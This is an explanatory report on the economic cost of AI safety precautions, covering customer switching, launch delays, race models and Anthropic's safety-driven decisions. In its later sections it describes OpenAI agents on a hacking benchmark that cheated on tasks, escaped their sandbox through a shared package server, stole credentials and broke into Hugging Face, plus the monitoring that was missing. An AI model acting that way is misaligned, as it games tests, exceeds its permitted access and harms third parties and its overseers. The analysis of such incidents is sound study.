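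Lisk's model allows for customers switching more readily between products in the same group (open or closed) than between groups. He found that when one product's price rises, usage of other products in its group grows roughly 13 to 15 times as much, in percentage terms, as usage of products in the other group. This difference matters for a rule that binds only some developers.

Suppose closed models have 80% of a market, including one product with 30%, and open models have the other 20%. That product would lose 7% of its customers if its developer alone adopted a safeguard. If a rule made all closed models adopt the safeguard and exempted open ones, the plain logit model predicts a loss of about 2%. With Lisk's estimate of how strongly customers stay within the closed or open group, the loss is about 0.5%. His data end in February 2026, and stronger open models released since then may have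 made customers more willing to switch to open ones.

Customers who already use several models can leave most easily. Fradkin found that popular apps on OpenRouter typically used several models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms on Microsoft's cloud service using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with one model and seemed to be experimenting with the others. A developer that counts only closed accounts may miss lost revenue, because a firm can move much of its work to another developer's model and remain a customer.

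### From a late launch to lost sales

A new model's sales are a poor measure of what a delay costs, because many of its buyers would have kept paying for the old one. Demirer and colleagues found that usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of its successor rose, and that closed developers often price a new version like the one it replaces. Delaying a model that mainly draws users from its similarly priced predecessor therefore loses little revenue at first. A delay to Gemini 2.0 Flash would have cost Google more, if its launch did bring in new usage.

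Suppose a new model would bring in $20 million a week after serving costs, but $15 million of that would come from customers who would otherwise use the developer's older model. A six-week delay then loses the developer $30 million of the $120 million the new model would have brought in. The developer may recover some of that loss, because some customers will only postpone their work. A company that wants to translate its archive can do it six weeks later, but one that wants to answer its customers' daily questions won't go back and buy the answers it missed. If a fifth of the $30 million is postponed work, the loss falls to $24 million.

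The developer may also lose customers who sign with a rival during the delay and stay there. If this costs $1 million a week at launch and the weekly loss halves every 13 weeks, the total is about $19 million. If the weekly loss takes a year to halve, the total is $75 million, three times the loss during the delay.

Companies have not held the lead on OpenRouter for long. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most used models in December had been on sale in February. Fradkin found that usage of a new model jumps at first and then settles within weeks, so a better product can win customers quickly even if it is released late.

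MIT FutureTech's workshop summary *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even though OpenRouter makes switching very easy. Testing a replacement takes effort, and firms may have built their software around how one model behaves. Customers with annual contracts probably switch even more slowly.

Customers' reluctance to switch protects a developer's existing business while its new model is late, but it also makes customers who chose a rival in the meantime harder to win back. A developer with many established customers and few new ones should therefore lose less from a short delay than one that is trying to enter the market.

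### Races for a prize

AI companies sometimes fear that whoever builds very powerful AI first will dominate the industry or more, so falling behind could lose them much more than a few months' sales. Economists and philosophers study this with race models, in which safety work slows a developer down or makes its product worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build AI in which each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance wins everything. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely a disaster is. Suppose a team has a capability of 10 and its rival has a capability of 8 and takes no precautions. The team still wins if it chooses a safety level of 1, but loses if it chooses 3. In a winner-take-all contest, a measure that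 makes no difference to a clear leader's result can therefore make a team with a narrow lead lose everything.

In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), developers split their spending between safety and performance. Performance determines how competitive each developer is, and safety determines the chance of a disaster. According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers choose more safety when one has an overwhelming advantage and less when they are evenly matched. A small advantage can be worse than none, because those just behind may give up safety to catch up.

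Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the scenario he used to study compute allocation to three competing labs. He uses a logit formula in which a later arrival date has the same effect as lower appeal:

chance of winning = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

T is the month in which a lab finishes, and κ measures how much finishing early matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a month's head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. If one of three otherwise equal labs finishes six weeks after the other two, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.1%.

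In Gan's main case, the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and the labs split the other half equally, whoever wins. A lab that delays alone loses about 2.75% of its expected value for each month of delay, 11 times what it would lose if all three labs delayed together. In a joint delay, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and each loses only 0.25% a month because it receives the money later.

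A common rule reduces each lab's loss by less if it leaves out a serious rival. Suppose there were a fourth equal lab abroad. If the other three delayed by six weeks and the fourth didn't, each of the three would lose 2.7% of its chance of winning, compared with 7.6% if it had delayed alone.

These figures leave out the ordinary sales lost while customers wait, because the labs in Gan's model earn nothing until they finish. Gan also didn't estimate κ from any market. He assumed that racing labs devote half their compute to research despite a 75% probability of catastrophe, and chose the κ that makes this worthwhile for them. When he lowers that probability to 25%, racing is less dangerous, so a much weaker incentive explains the same behaviour, and his equations imply a κ of only about 0.01.

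### What winner-take-all adds to the estimate

The table shows how much a six-week delay costs one of three equal labs under different assumptions about the contest. The prize is half of the total value in every row, and the calculation excludes the small loss from receiving the money later.

| Assumption | Chance of the prize after the delay | Expected value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving early makes no difference | 33.3% | 0% |
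| Gan's model with a 25% probability of catastrophe | 33.0% | 0.4% |
| Gan's main case | 31.1% | 3.4% |
| First to finish wins, each date uncertain by about six months | 27.1% | 9.3% |
| First to finish wins, all dates known | 0% | 50% |

If the winner took everything, all these losses would double. A developer that assumes that a winner-take-all race is certain can therefore estimate the cost of a six-week delay at about 15 times the figure in Gan's main case.

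Most of this difference comes from assuming that everyone knows the finishing dates. The fourth row is also a winner-take-all race, but each lab's date has a typical error of six months, distributed like tastes in the logit model. A lab that starts level and slips by six weeks could still easily finish first. Real developers face this kind of uncertainty, so the 50% loss is an extreme case even if only one lab can win.

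There are still serious reasons to expect the first lab to take most of the gains. If AI speeds up AI research, a constant lead in months becomes a growing lead in capability. In Gan's scenario, a lab reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and the end after 18. A rival three months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished, and the leader might win the best customers, staff and chips before the rival caught up. The OpenRouter data come from a period when leading models were much closer in capability than that, so the fast turnover of 2025 doesn't rule this out.

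However, the rival in this example finishes three months later. Customers can then switch to it or divide their work between the two, unless the leader has already done something irreversible. Fradkin also notes that limited computing capacity may prevent one company from serving the whole market. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's assumption is much more plausible if the first powerful AI gives its owner lasting control over its rivals than if it is simply a better product.

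An estimator who is unsure which case applies can weight the loss in each by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a winner-take-all race and a 90% chance of Gan's main case. The expected loss from a six-week delay is then about 8% if everyone knows the finishing dates in such a race, and about 4% if each date is uncertain by six months.

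## What have companies' own safety decisions cost them in money?

Anthropic has turned away business several times since 2022, citing safety, and its executives have put dollar figures on some of these decisions, once under oath. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead. Its revenue kept growing, but growth alone doesn't show that these decisions cost little, because a company whose sales grow more than tenfold in a year can lose billions in revenue and still grow.

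### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began releasing Claude that month, once other public systems had nearly caught up. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won most of the consumer market.

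Anthropic gave no forecast of the lost revenue, so an estimator has to infer it from later revenue figures. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was reportedly earning about $1.6 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was roughly $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital. If an earlier launch would have put Claude in ChatGPT's place, the decision not to launch earlier was costing Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year by then.

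The assumption that an earlier Claude would have matched ChatGPT is very generous, because Anthropic was a small research company with few chips and no experience of running a consumer product. Releasing early didn't guarantee success either. Meta released two public language-model demonstrations in 2022 and took one of them, Galactica, offline after three days. If an earlier Claude had a one-in-ten chance of matching ChatGPT, the expected loss falls to about $150 million a year at the start of 2024.

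The loss may have lasted much longer among consumers than among businesses. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, in which Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in late 2025. By 2026 about 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, while OpenAI still relied mainly on consumers.

### Chinese-controlled customers

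In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company majority-owned by firms based in China or in other countries it does not serve. It already did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese groups could still buy access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic feared that the Chinese state could make these owners hand over data, and that the owners could use Claude's answers to train competing models. The second concern is also commercial, so only part of the ban's cost counts as the cost of a safety measure.

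An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". In February 2026 Amodei put the figure at several hundred million. He was arguing with the Pentagon at the time about whether Anthropic was a security risk, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice. Anthropic made the same point in court, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

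If the true loss was $200 million a year, it would have been about 4% of Anthropic's run rate at the time, which was a little over $5 billion. The run rate grew by roughly $200 million a week to reach $9 billion by the end of the year, so nobody could have seen the loss in the total.

However, the banned customers would probably have grown too. If they had remained 4% of the business, Anthropic would have earned about $1.4 billion more in the first nine months of 2026. A forecast in dollars can soon be far too low for a company growing this fast.

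The loss also depends on how well Anthropic enforces the ban. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) cites the company's amended share prospectus. Customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its $33.2 billion in revenue over those nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, and Anthropic did not disclose how many of these customers were Chinese-controlled. If many were, much of the forecast loss had not yet happened.

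### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The department later asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for firms from unfriendly countries.

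At first Anthropic insisted this would have little effect on its business, according to Semafor. A few days later, on 9 March, it sued, and three executives gave sworn estimates of the damage. The table uses the list in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

| Executive | Business at risk | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, finance | Work done for the department | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 |
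| Krishna Rao | Sales to defence contractors and others that depend on the department | 50–100% of that revenue |
| Krishna Rao | The whole company | "Multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy, public sector | Existing and expected defence contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| Thiyagu Ramasamy | All public-sector sales, if contractors cut ties | Much or all of more than $500 million a year |
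| Paul Smith, sales | Individual deals lost, cut, paused or disrupted | About $300 million in total |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses several times. Smith's total (the sum of the deals he listed) is mostly business Anthropic still hoped to win. It includes more than $100 million in expected sales through a partner that switched to a rival model, and about $180 million in negotiations with financial institutions. An estimator should multiply each amount by the chance that Anthropic would otherwise have closed the deal.

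The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of Rao's declaration. His largest figure depends on how customers interpreted the government's actions. Hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk if customers thought the ban covered only work for the department, and far more if they feared losing government contracts for buying anything from Anthropic. Rao's team weighted the outcomes by how likely each customer was to take the broader view. For example, if a group of customers would have spent $4 billion, and a quarter of them take the broader view and cut their spending by 80%, the expected loss is $800 million.

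Anthropic forecast little harm from the designation one week and billions of dollars in harm the next. Both forecasts could be honest, because the first concerned the designation's legal scope and the second the fear it caused. But each also suited its audience. Anthropic wanted to reassure customers with the first, and it used the second to urge a judge to act quickly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*.

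Customers' reactions varied. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. The arms maker Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it didn't depend on any one supplier of language models. A customer that can switch so easily has little reason to take a legal risk by staying with Anthropic.

Anthropic's revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. Rao's forecast could still be right, because revenue might have been even higher without the dispute. If, for example, the dispute cost $500 million in second-quarter sales, revenue would otherwise have grown by 155% instead of 144%, and an outsider couldn't tell which rate was normal.

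Rao's forecast also assumed that the government's actions would stand. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that they were retaliatory and violated the company's right to free speech, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. More than six months after the designation, the company still wrote only that it "may experience material revenue losses" in its prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies usually word such warnings cautiously, so this is weak evidence that the losses were small.

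Anthropic's shortage of compute probably reduced the revenue it lost. A company that can't meet demand can give another customer the chips a departing one was using, so it loses only the difference between what the two would pay.

Keeping the two bans put at most the $200 million contract directly at risk. The rest of the loss came from the government's response, and another developer that refused the same uses might lose only its contract. But an estimate made in advance should allow for retaliation, because even a 10% chance of losing $3 billion adds $300 million to the expected cost, more than the contract was worth.

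### Google and a $10 billion contract

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

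Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required, so it might well have lost the competition anyway. If it had a 10% chance of winning, it gave up $1 billion in expected revenue, and less in profit.

Google in the end lost almost nothing by withdrawing from the competition for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021. The following year, Google was one of four companies to win a place on the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion. A contract's headline value can therefore be a very poor estimate of what a company gives up by declining it.

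### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws made it dangerous in the wrong hands. About two months later the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fable 5 redirects high-risk questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Sureka, *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5*).

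Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a forecast of the sales it gave up by restricting Mythos. Counting two months of what a public Mythos would have earned would overstate the loss, because much of that money would have come from customers who were already paying for Opus. The company's run rate rose from $30 billion to $47 billion between early in the second quarter and late May, while Mythos was still restricted.

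The revenue lost by restricting a model also depends on how much compute the model needs. Fable 5 cost customers twice as much per word as Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Suppose Anthropic could have sold Mythos at that price, and that it had chips earning $1 billion a month running Opus. If Mythos needed twice as much compute per word as Opus, the same chips would still earn $1 billion a month, so restricting Mythos would cost nothing while chips were scarce. If it needed only 1.6 times as much, the chips would earn $1.25 billion a month, so a two-month restriction would cost $500 million. If it needed 2.5 times as much, Anthropic would have earned more by restricting it.

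An estimate based on sales in the following months could easily count sales lost for another reason as a cost of Anthropic's own caution. In June the US Department of Commerce imposed export restrictions on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions.

### Data retention for Fable

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping every customer's questions and answers for 30 days. Many businesses had agreements that Anthropic would keep nothing, and they had to give up that protection to use the new model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* describes the rule as "part of our safety work".

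The rule seems to have been a safety measure. Some attacks are visible only across many requests, for example when someone rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version works. Anthropic said it would not train models on the data without permission. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not do the same. The rule also had some commercial benefit, since monitoring can catch criminals who use a customer's stolen password.

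OpenAI, by contrast, promised business customers in August that it would continue to keep none of their data, even for its most capable models. Anthropic relented on 2 September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt Anthropic's models and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. Anthropic announced a system that stores the data on customer-controlled servers, and let eligible customers use Fable without any retention until the system was ready. It was available by 23 November, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

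The rule lost Anthropic some sales of Fable, but it didn't necessarily lose those customers, because the rule didn't apply to older models. A bank that refused Fable could keep paying for Opus.

The rule was in force for about two months of the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed. The size of the slowdown depends on the baseline. Revenue would have been $11 billion higher if it had grown by 144% again, but only $1.4 billion higher if it had grown by the same number of dollars as in the second quarter. The second comparison is more plausible for a company of this size.

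Even that $1.4 billion had several causes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to the discussion of Fable's retention problem on page 49 of the prospectus, but also mentions unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull. If the price cuts and discounts explain $600 million and the retention rule explains, at a guess, 25% of the remaining $800 million, the rule cost about $200 million in the third quarter.

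Anthropic could estimate the lost revenue much better from its own records. The rule changed nothing for customers who had never had a zero-retention agreement, so Anthropic could compare them with customers who had. If spending by similar companies in the two groups grew at the same rate before June, diverged over the summer and converged again after 2 September, the gap would be a good estimate of the lost revenue.

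### Anthropic's shares and the training delay

Investors' reactions offer another way to estimate the cost of a safety decision, because a share price reflects expected profits many years ahead. An event study estimates what an announcement was worth from the move in the share price, after subtracting the move that would have been likely anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

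Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. Economists usually estimate both from several months of trading before the announcement. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value converts it to dollars.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced its six-week training delay. They rose 15.9% over the whole day. If the market had opened 1% higher and Anthropic's β was 2, the market's rise would account for two of the seven percentage points, leaving an abnormal return of about 5%. An index of AI companies would be a better comparison than the whole stock market, because news about AI affects all their share prices.

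But nobody could estimate Anthropic's β reliably. The company had been listed since 19 November, so only six trading days came before the announcement, giving five daily changes between closing prices. Suppose those changes had a standard deviation of 5%. To be statistically significant at the 95% level, the next day's change would have to differ from their average by about 15%, compared with about 10% if the same standard deviation came from a long history. The opening rise falls well short of either threshold, and the full day's rise, before any adjustment for the market, only narrowly passes the higher one.

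Investors also had news other than the delay to react to. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and he proposed laws that would limit how fast all developers could use AI to build better AI. Investors may have liked the prospect of rules that also slowed Anthropic's rivals. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of a very powerful model. Nolan reports that Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were overblown.

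The size of the rise also suggests that investors were reacting to more than six weeks of sales. An abnormal return of 5% is worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from one of Anthropic's 2026 funding rounds. The company's entire revenue for six weeks was under $8 billion at the third quarter's rate.

The rise therefore can't show that the delay cost nothing, or that it made money. If the delay alone lowered the shares' value by 3.4%, the loss in Gan's main model of a race between three labs, the other news would have needed to raise it by about 11% to produce the opening price, which is quite possible. But if investors had believed that a six-week delay would halve Anthropic's value, as in the most extreme winner-take-all race, the other news would have had to more than double it. The share price is good evidence that investors didn't believe this, though they could be wrong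 about the race.

Studying many announcements of delays by different companies would give a much more reliable answer, because unrelated news would tend to cancel out.

### Customers and staff gained

Caution can also bring in business, and a safety measure's net cost is its total cost minus those gains. The clearest evidence comes from the Pentagon dispute. The journalist Barbara Booth reported that Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store on 28 February. According to data from the research firm Sensor Tower, cited by Quartz, downloads of Claude rose 51% over the weekend when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and the number of people deleting ChatGPT rose 295% in a day. Card payment data from about 28 million US consumers also showed a surge in new paid subscriptions to Claude.

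The financial effects were probably smaller than these percentages make them seem. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deletes the app on a normal day, a 295% increase means losing about three more users in every 1,000. Consumers provided only about 15% of Anthropic's revenue. If the dispute had permanently raised consumer revenue by half, the gain would have been around $1.7 billion over the first nine months of 2026. That could offset much of Rao's forecast loss, but one weekend of publicity is unlikely to produce a lasting rise of that size.

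Quartz also reports that the number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, to over 1,000. Most of that growth probably had little to do with the dispute, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was becoming popular at the same time. Some businesses may have trusted the company more after it stood by its restrictions, but more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about being associated with it.

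Caution may be worth more in hiring. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic could test the claim by asking new employees what other offers they turned down and how much more pay they would have needed to accept one. If 1,000 employees each accepted $200,000 a year less than a rival offered because they trusted Anthropic's approach to safety, that trust would save the company $200 million a year.

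A company can lose this advantage if people stop believing it is cautious. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026 and that one employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety concerns. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. A delay like the one in November may therefore benefit a company partly by keeping staff who would otherwise have left, a benefit that won't appear in sales figures.

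## Why is the cost of a precaution nobody took so hard to observe?

When a developer skips a precaution, nobody sees how late, expensive or weak its model would have been with the precaution in place. There are also no test logs, compute records or lost contracts like those that help to estimate the cost of a measure the developer did take.

### The missing outcome

Suppose Y₁ is the week a model launches if its developer takes a precaution, and Y₀ is the week it launches if the developer doesn't. The cost in time is:

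delay = Y₁ − Y₀

Only one of these launches happens, so a developer knows Y₁ if it took the precaution or Y₀ if it didn't, and has to estimate the other. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies equally to compute, capability and revenue. A developer that skipped the precaution often has to estimate Y₁ without ever having tried the work.

Comparing two developers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose developer A tests its model for deception and launches 20 weeks after pretraining, while developer B skips the test and launches after 14. The six-week gap has two parts:

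gap = (Y₁ for A − Y₀ for A) + (Y₀ for A − Y₀ for B)

If A would have needed 18 weeks even without the test, the test added two weeks, and the other four come from differences between the companies. Those four weeks are selection bias, which can be large because developers choose their own precautions, and a company with an unusually dangerous or troublesome model has more reason to test it.

Medical researchers deal with selection bias by randomly assigning treatments to many patients. There are too few frontier models to test safety measures this way. If a developer's launch times ordinarily vary by about four weeks, it would need about 28 launches with a measure and 28 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-week delay. By then the models would have changed so much that the early launches would be a poor guide to the later ones.

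### Cheap measures first

Developers tend to adopt the least costly precautions first, so the costs we can observe are lower than those of the precautions they skip. Suppose ten measures would delay a launch by one day, two days and so on up to ten. A developer that adopts the three with the shortest delays will observe an average delay of two days, but the remaining seven would average seven days.

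OpenAI's recovery from its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be an example. The company stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work to see whether it could safely resume. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, but in mid-August many tests and training jobs for its Astra model were still waiting for stronger security. A cost estimate based on the work that resumed first would probably have been too low. The order didn't depend only on ease, though, because OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

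Practice has the opposite effect. Anthropic cut the overhead of its classifiers from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, so the first figure was a poor forecast of the long-run overhead. If each doubling of experience cuts the time a test takes by a fifth, a test that takes ten days the first time will take about five days the eighth time. Developers get no practice with a measure they never take, so its estimated cost may stay too high for years. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

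### Rivals and secret records

A precaution can also change what rivals do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its control over them, but dropped that promise in February 2026. To estimate what such a pause would have cost, we would need to know whether competitors would have paused too or used the time to get ahead.

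After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and found three similar incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. As with launch dates, comparing OpenAI with rivals that followed this advice would hide part of the cost of OpenAI's new precautions.

The records that would help most are secret. OpenAI has written that its new security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total in dollars or weeks. It let outsiders study the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices, investigating how the agents behaved but not what precautions would have cost. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on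 Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Companies may also have reasons to misreport their costs.

### The harm from skipping a precaution

The harm from skipping a precaution is just as hard to observe, because usually nothing happens. If a developer runs 100 tests without a safeguard and has no accident, the chance of an accident could be as high as about 3% per test (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). If an accident would cost $100 million, skipping the safeguard could cost an average of $3 million per test, even though the accounts show no loss.

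Skipping a precaution can also cause harm long after the saving, and the harm may fall on other people. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on a shared server on 12 May 2026, broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and set off the alert that exposed them on 19 July. Accounts closed at the end of June would have included whatever OpenAI saved by not monitoring the agents, but none of the damage.

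### The attack on Hugging Face

The hacking test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used a software package server as a message board and reached the internet through it. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

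The agents were trying to cheat. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% (198 tasks) were ones that no model had ever solved. They looked for answers elsewhere, used passwords and access keys that people had accidentally left public, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained some private data. According to METR figures in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

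Agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the agents stored stolen credentials on another company's storage service and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Several precautions were missing, and they would have had quite different costs.

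| Precaution | Situation before the attack | Main cost of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents' reasoning and actions | OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal coding, but not these tests | Compute and staff time |
| Using the instructions and action checks from its products | OpenAI left them out of the tests | Less information about what the models could do |
| Blocking dangerous hacking requests | OpenAI turned the filters off on purpose | The test would no longer measure hacking ability |
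| Closing indirect routes to the internet | The shared software server had unknown flaws | Engineering time and less convenient research |
| Stopping after early warnings | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, and testing resumed on 7 July after an outage | Later test results |

Monitoring's overhead is the easiest of these to estimate, because OpenAI already had monitoring and could have added it without changing the test. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. It also found that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

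### What the response cost

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that by early August OpenAI had used 3 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to investigate the attack. Three outside experts estimated that this cost between $4 million and $15 million, most likely about $7 million. OpenAI may have taken the chips from its existing research budget, in which case it gave up the research they would have been used for. If the chips would otherwise have served customers at the 70% margin that Forlini cites, $7 million of compute would have brought in about $23 million in revenue.

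At an overhead of 20%, 3 million GPU-hours would have been enough to monitor 15 million GPU-hours of agents' work. About 9,200 chips running continuously from the first message in May to the alert in July would use those 15 million GPU-hours. If the unmonitored tests used less than 15 million, monitoring them would have taken less compute than the investigation did. This comparison leaves out the staff needed to deal with false alarms.

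The investigation was only part of OpenAI's cost. The company also paused some training, rebuilt the compromised cluster and stopped all work on the research model and others derived from it. It has not published a figure for any of this.

Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. Its staff struggled to tell real attack code from harmless test code that the agents had scattered through its systems, so they rebuilt whatever they were unsure about. Other companies' safeguards made the work harder. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to review more than 17,000 actions.

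The $100 million in the headline of Ticong's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* is a demand, not a measured loss. Amodei called the economic damage "minimal". Good records could narrow this range, and Ticong advises companies in this position to track their labour and outside expenses from the start. It may still be unclear who has to pay, since Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists liability among the unresolved questions.

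### Limits of a single incident

One attack is almost no evidence of how often such attacks happen. If this was the only such attack in a year, the 95% interval for the average rate runs from one every 40 years to more than five a year. OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but less serious incidents have happened elsewhere. Anthropic had three, and *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes another, in which a Meta model hacked an outside system during testing.

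The damage in July is also a poor guide to the damage next time. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He heads a rival company, but even a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage adds $2 billion to the expected harm, far more than Hugging Face demanded.

We can't be sure that monitoring would have prevented the attack, either. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, after studying what the agents had done. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the server as a message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

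OpenAI's bill for the response doesn't show what the missing precautions would have cost, either. Part of it paid for cleanup, and emergency work may cost more than planned work. But OpenAI would have had to pay for precautions on every similar test, including those where nothing went wrong.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

When researchers can't arrange a comparison themselves, they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April, while people in neighbouring countries still had access.

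Economists compare the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

If programmers' output fell by 3% in other countries because Easter was approaching, and by 5% in Italy, the ban would account for two percentage points of Italy's fall. This works only if Italy's output would have followed the same trend as the other countries' without the ban.

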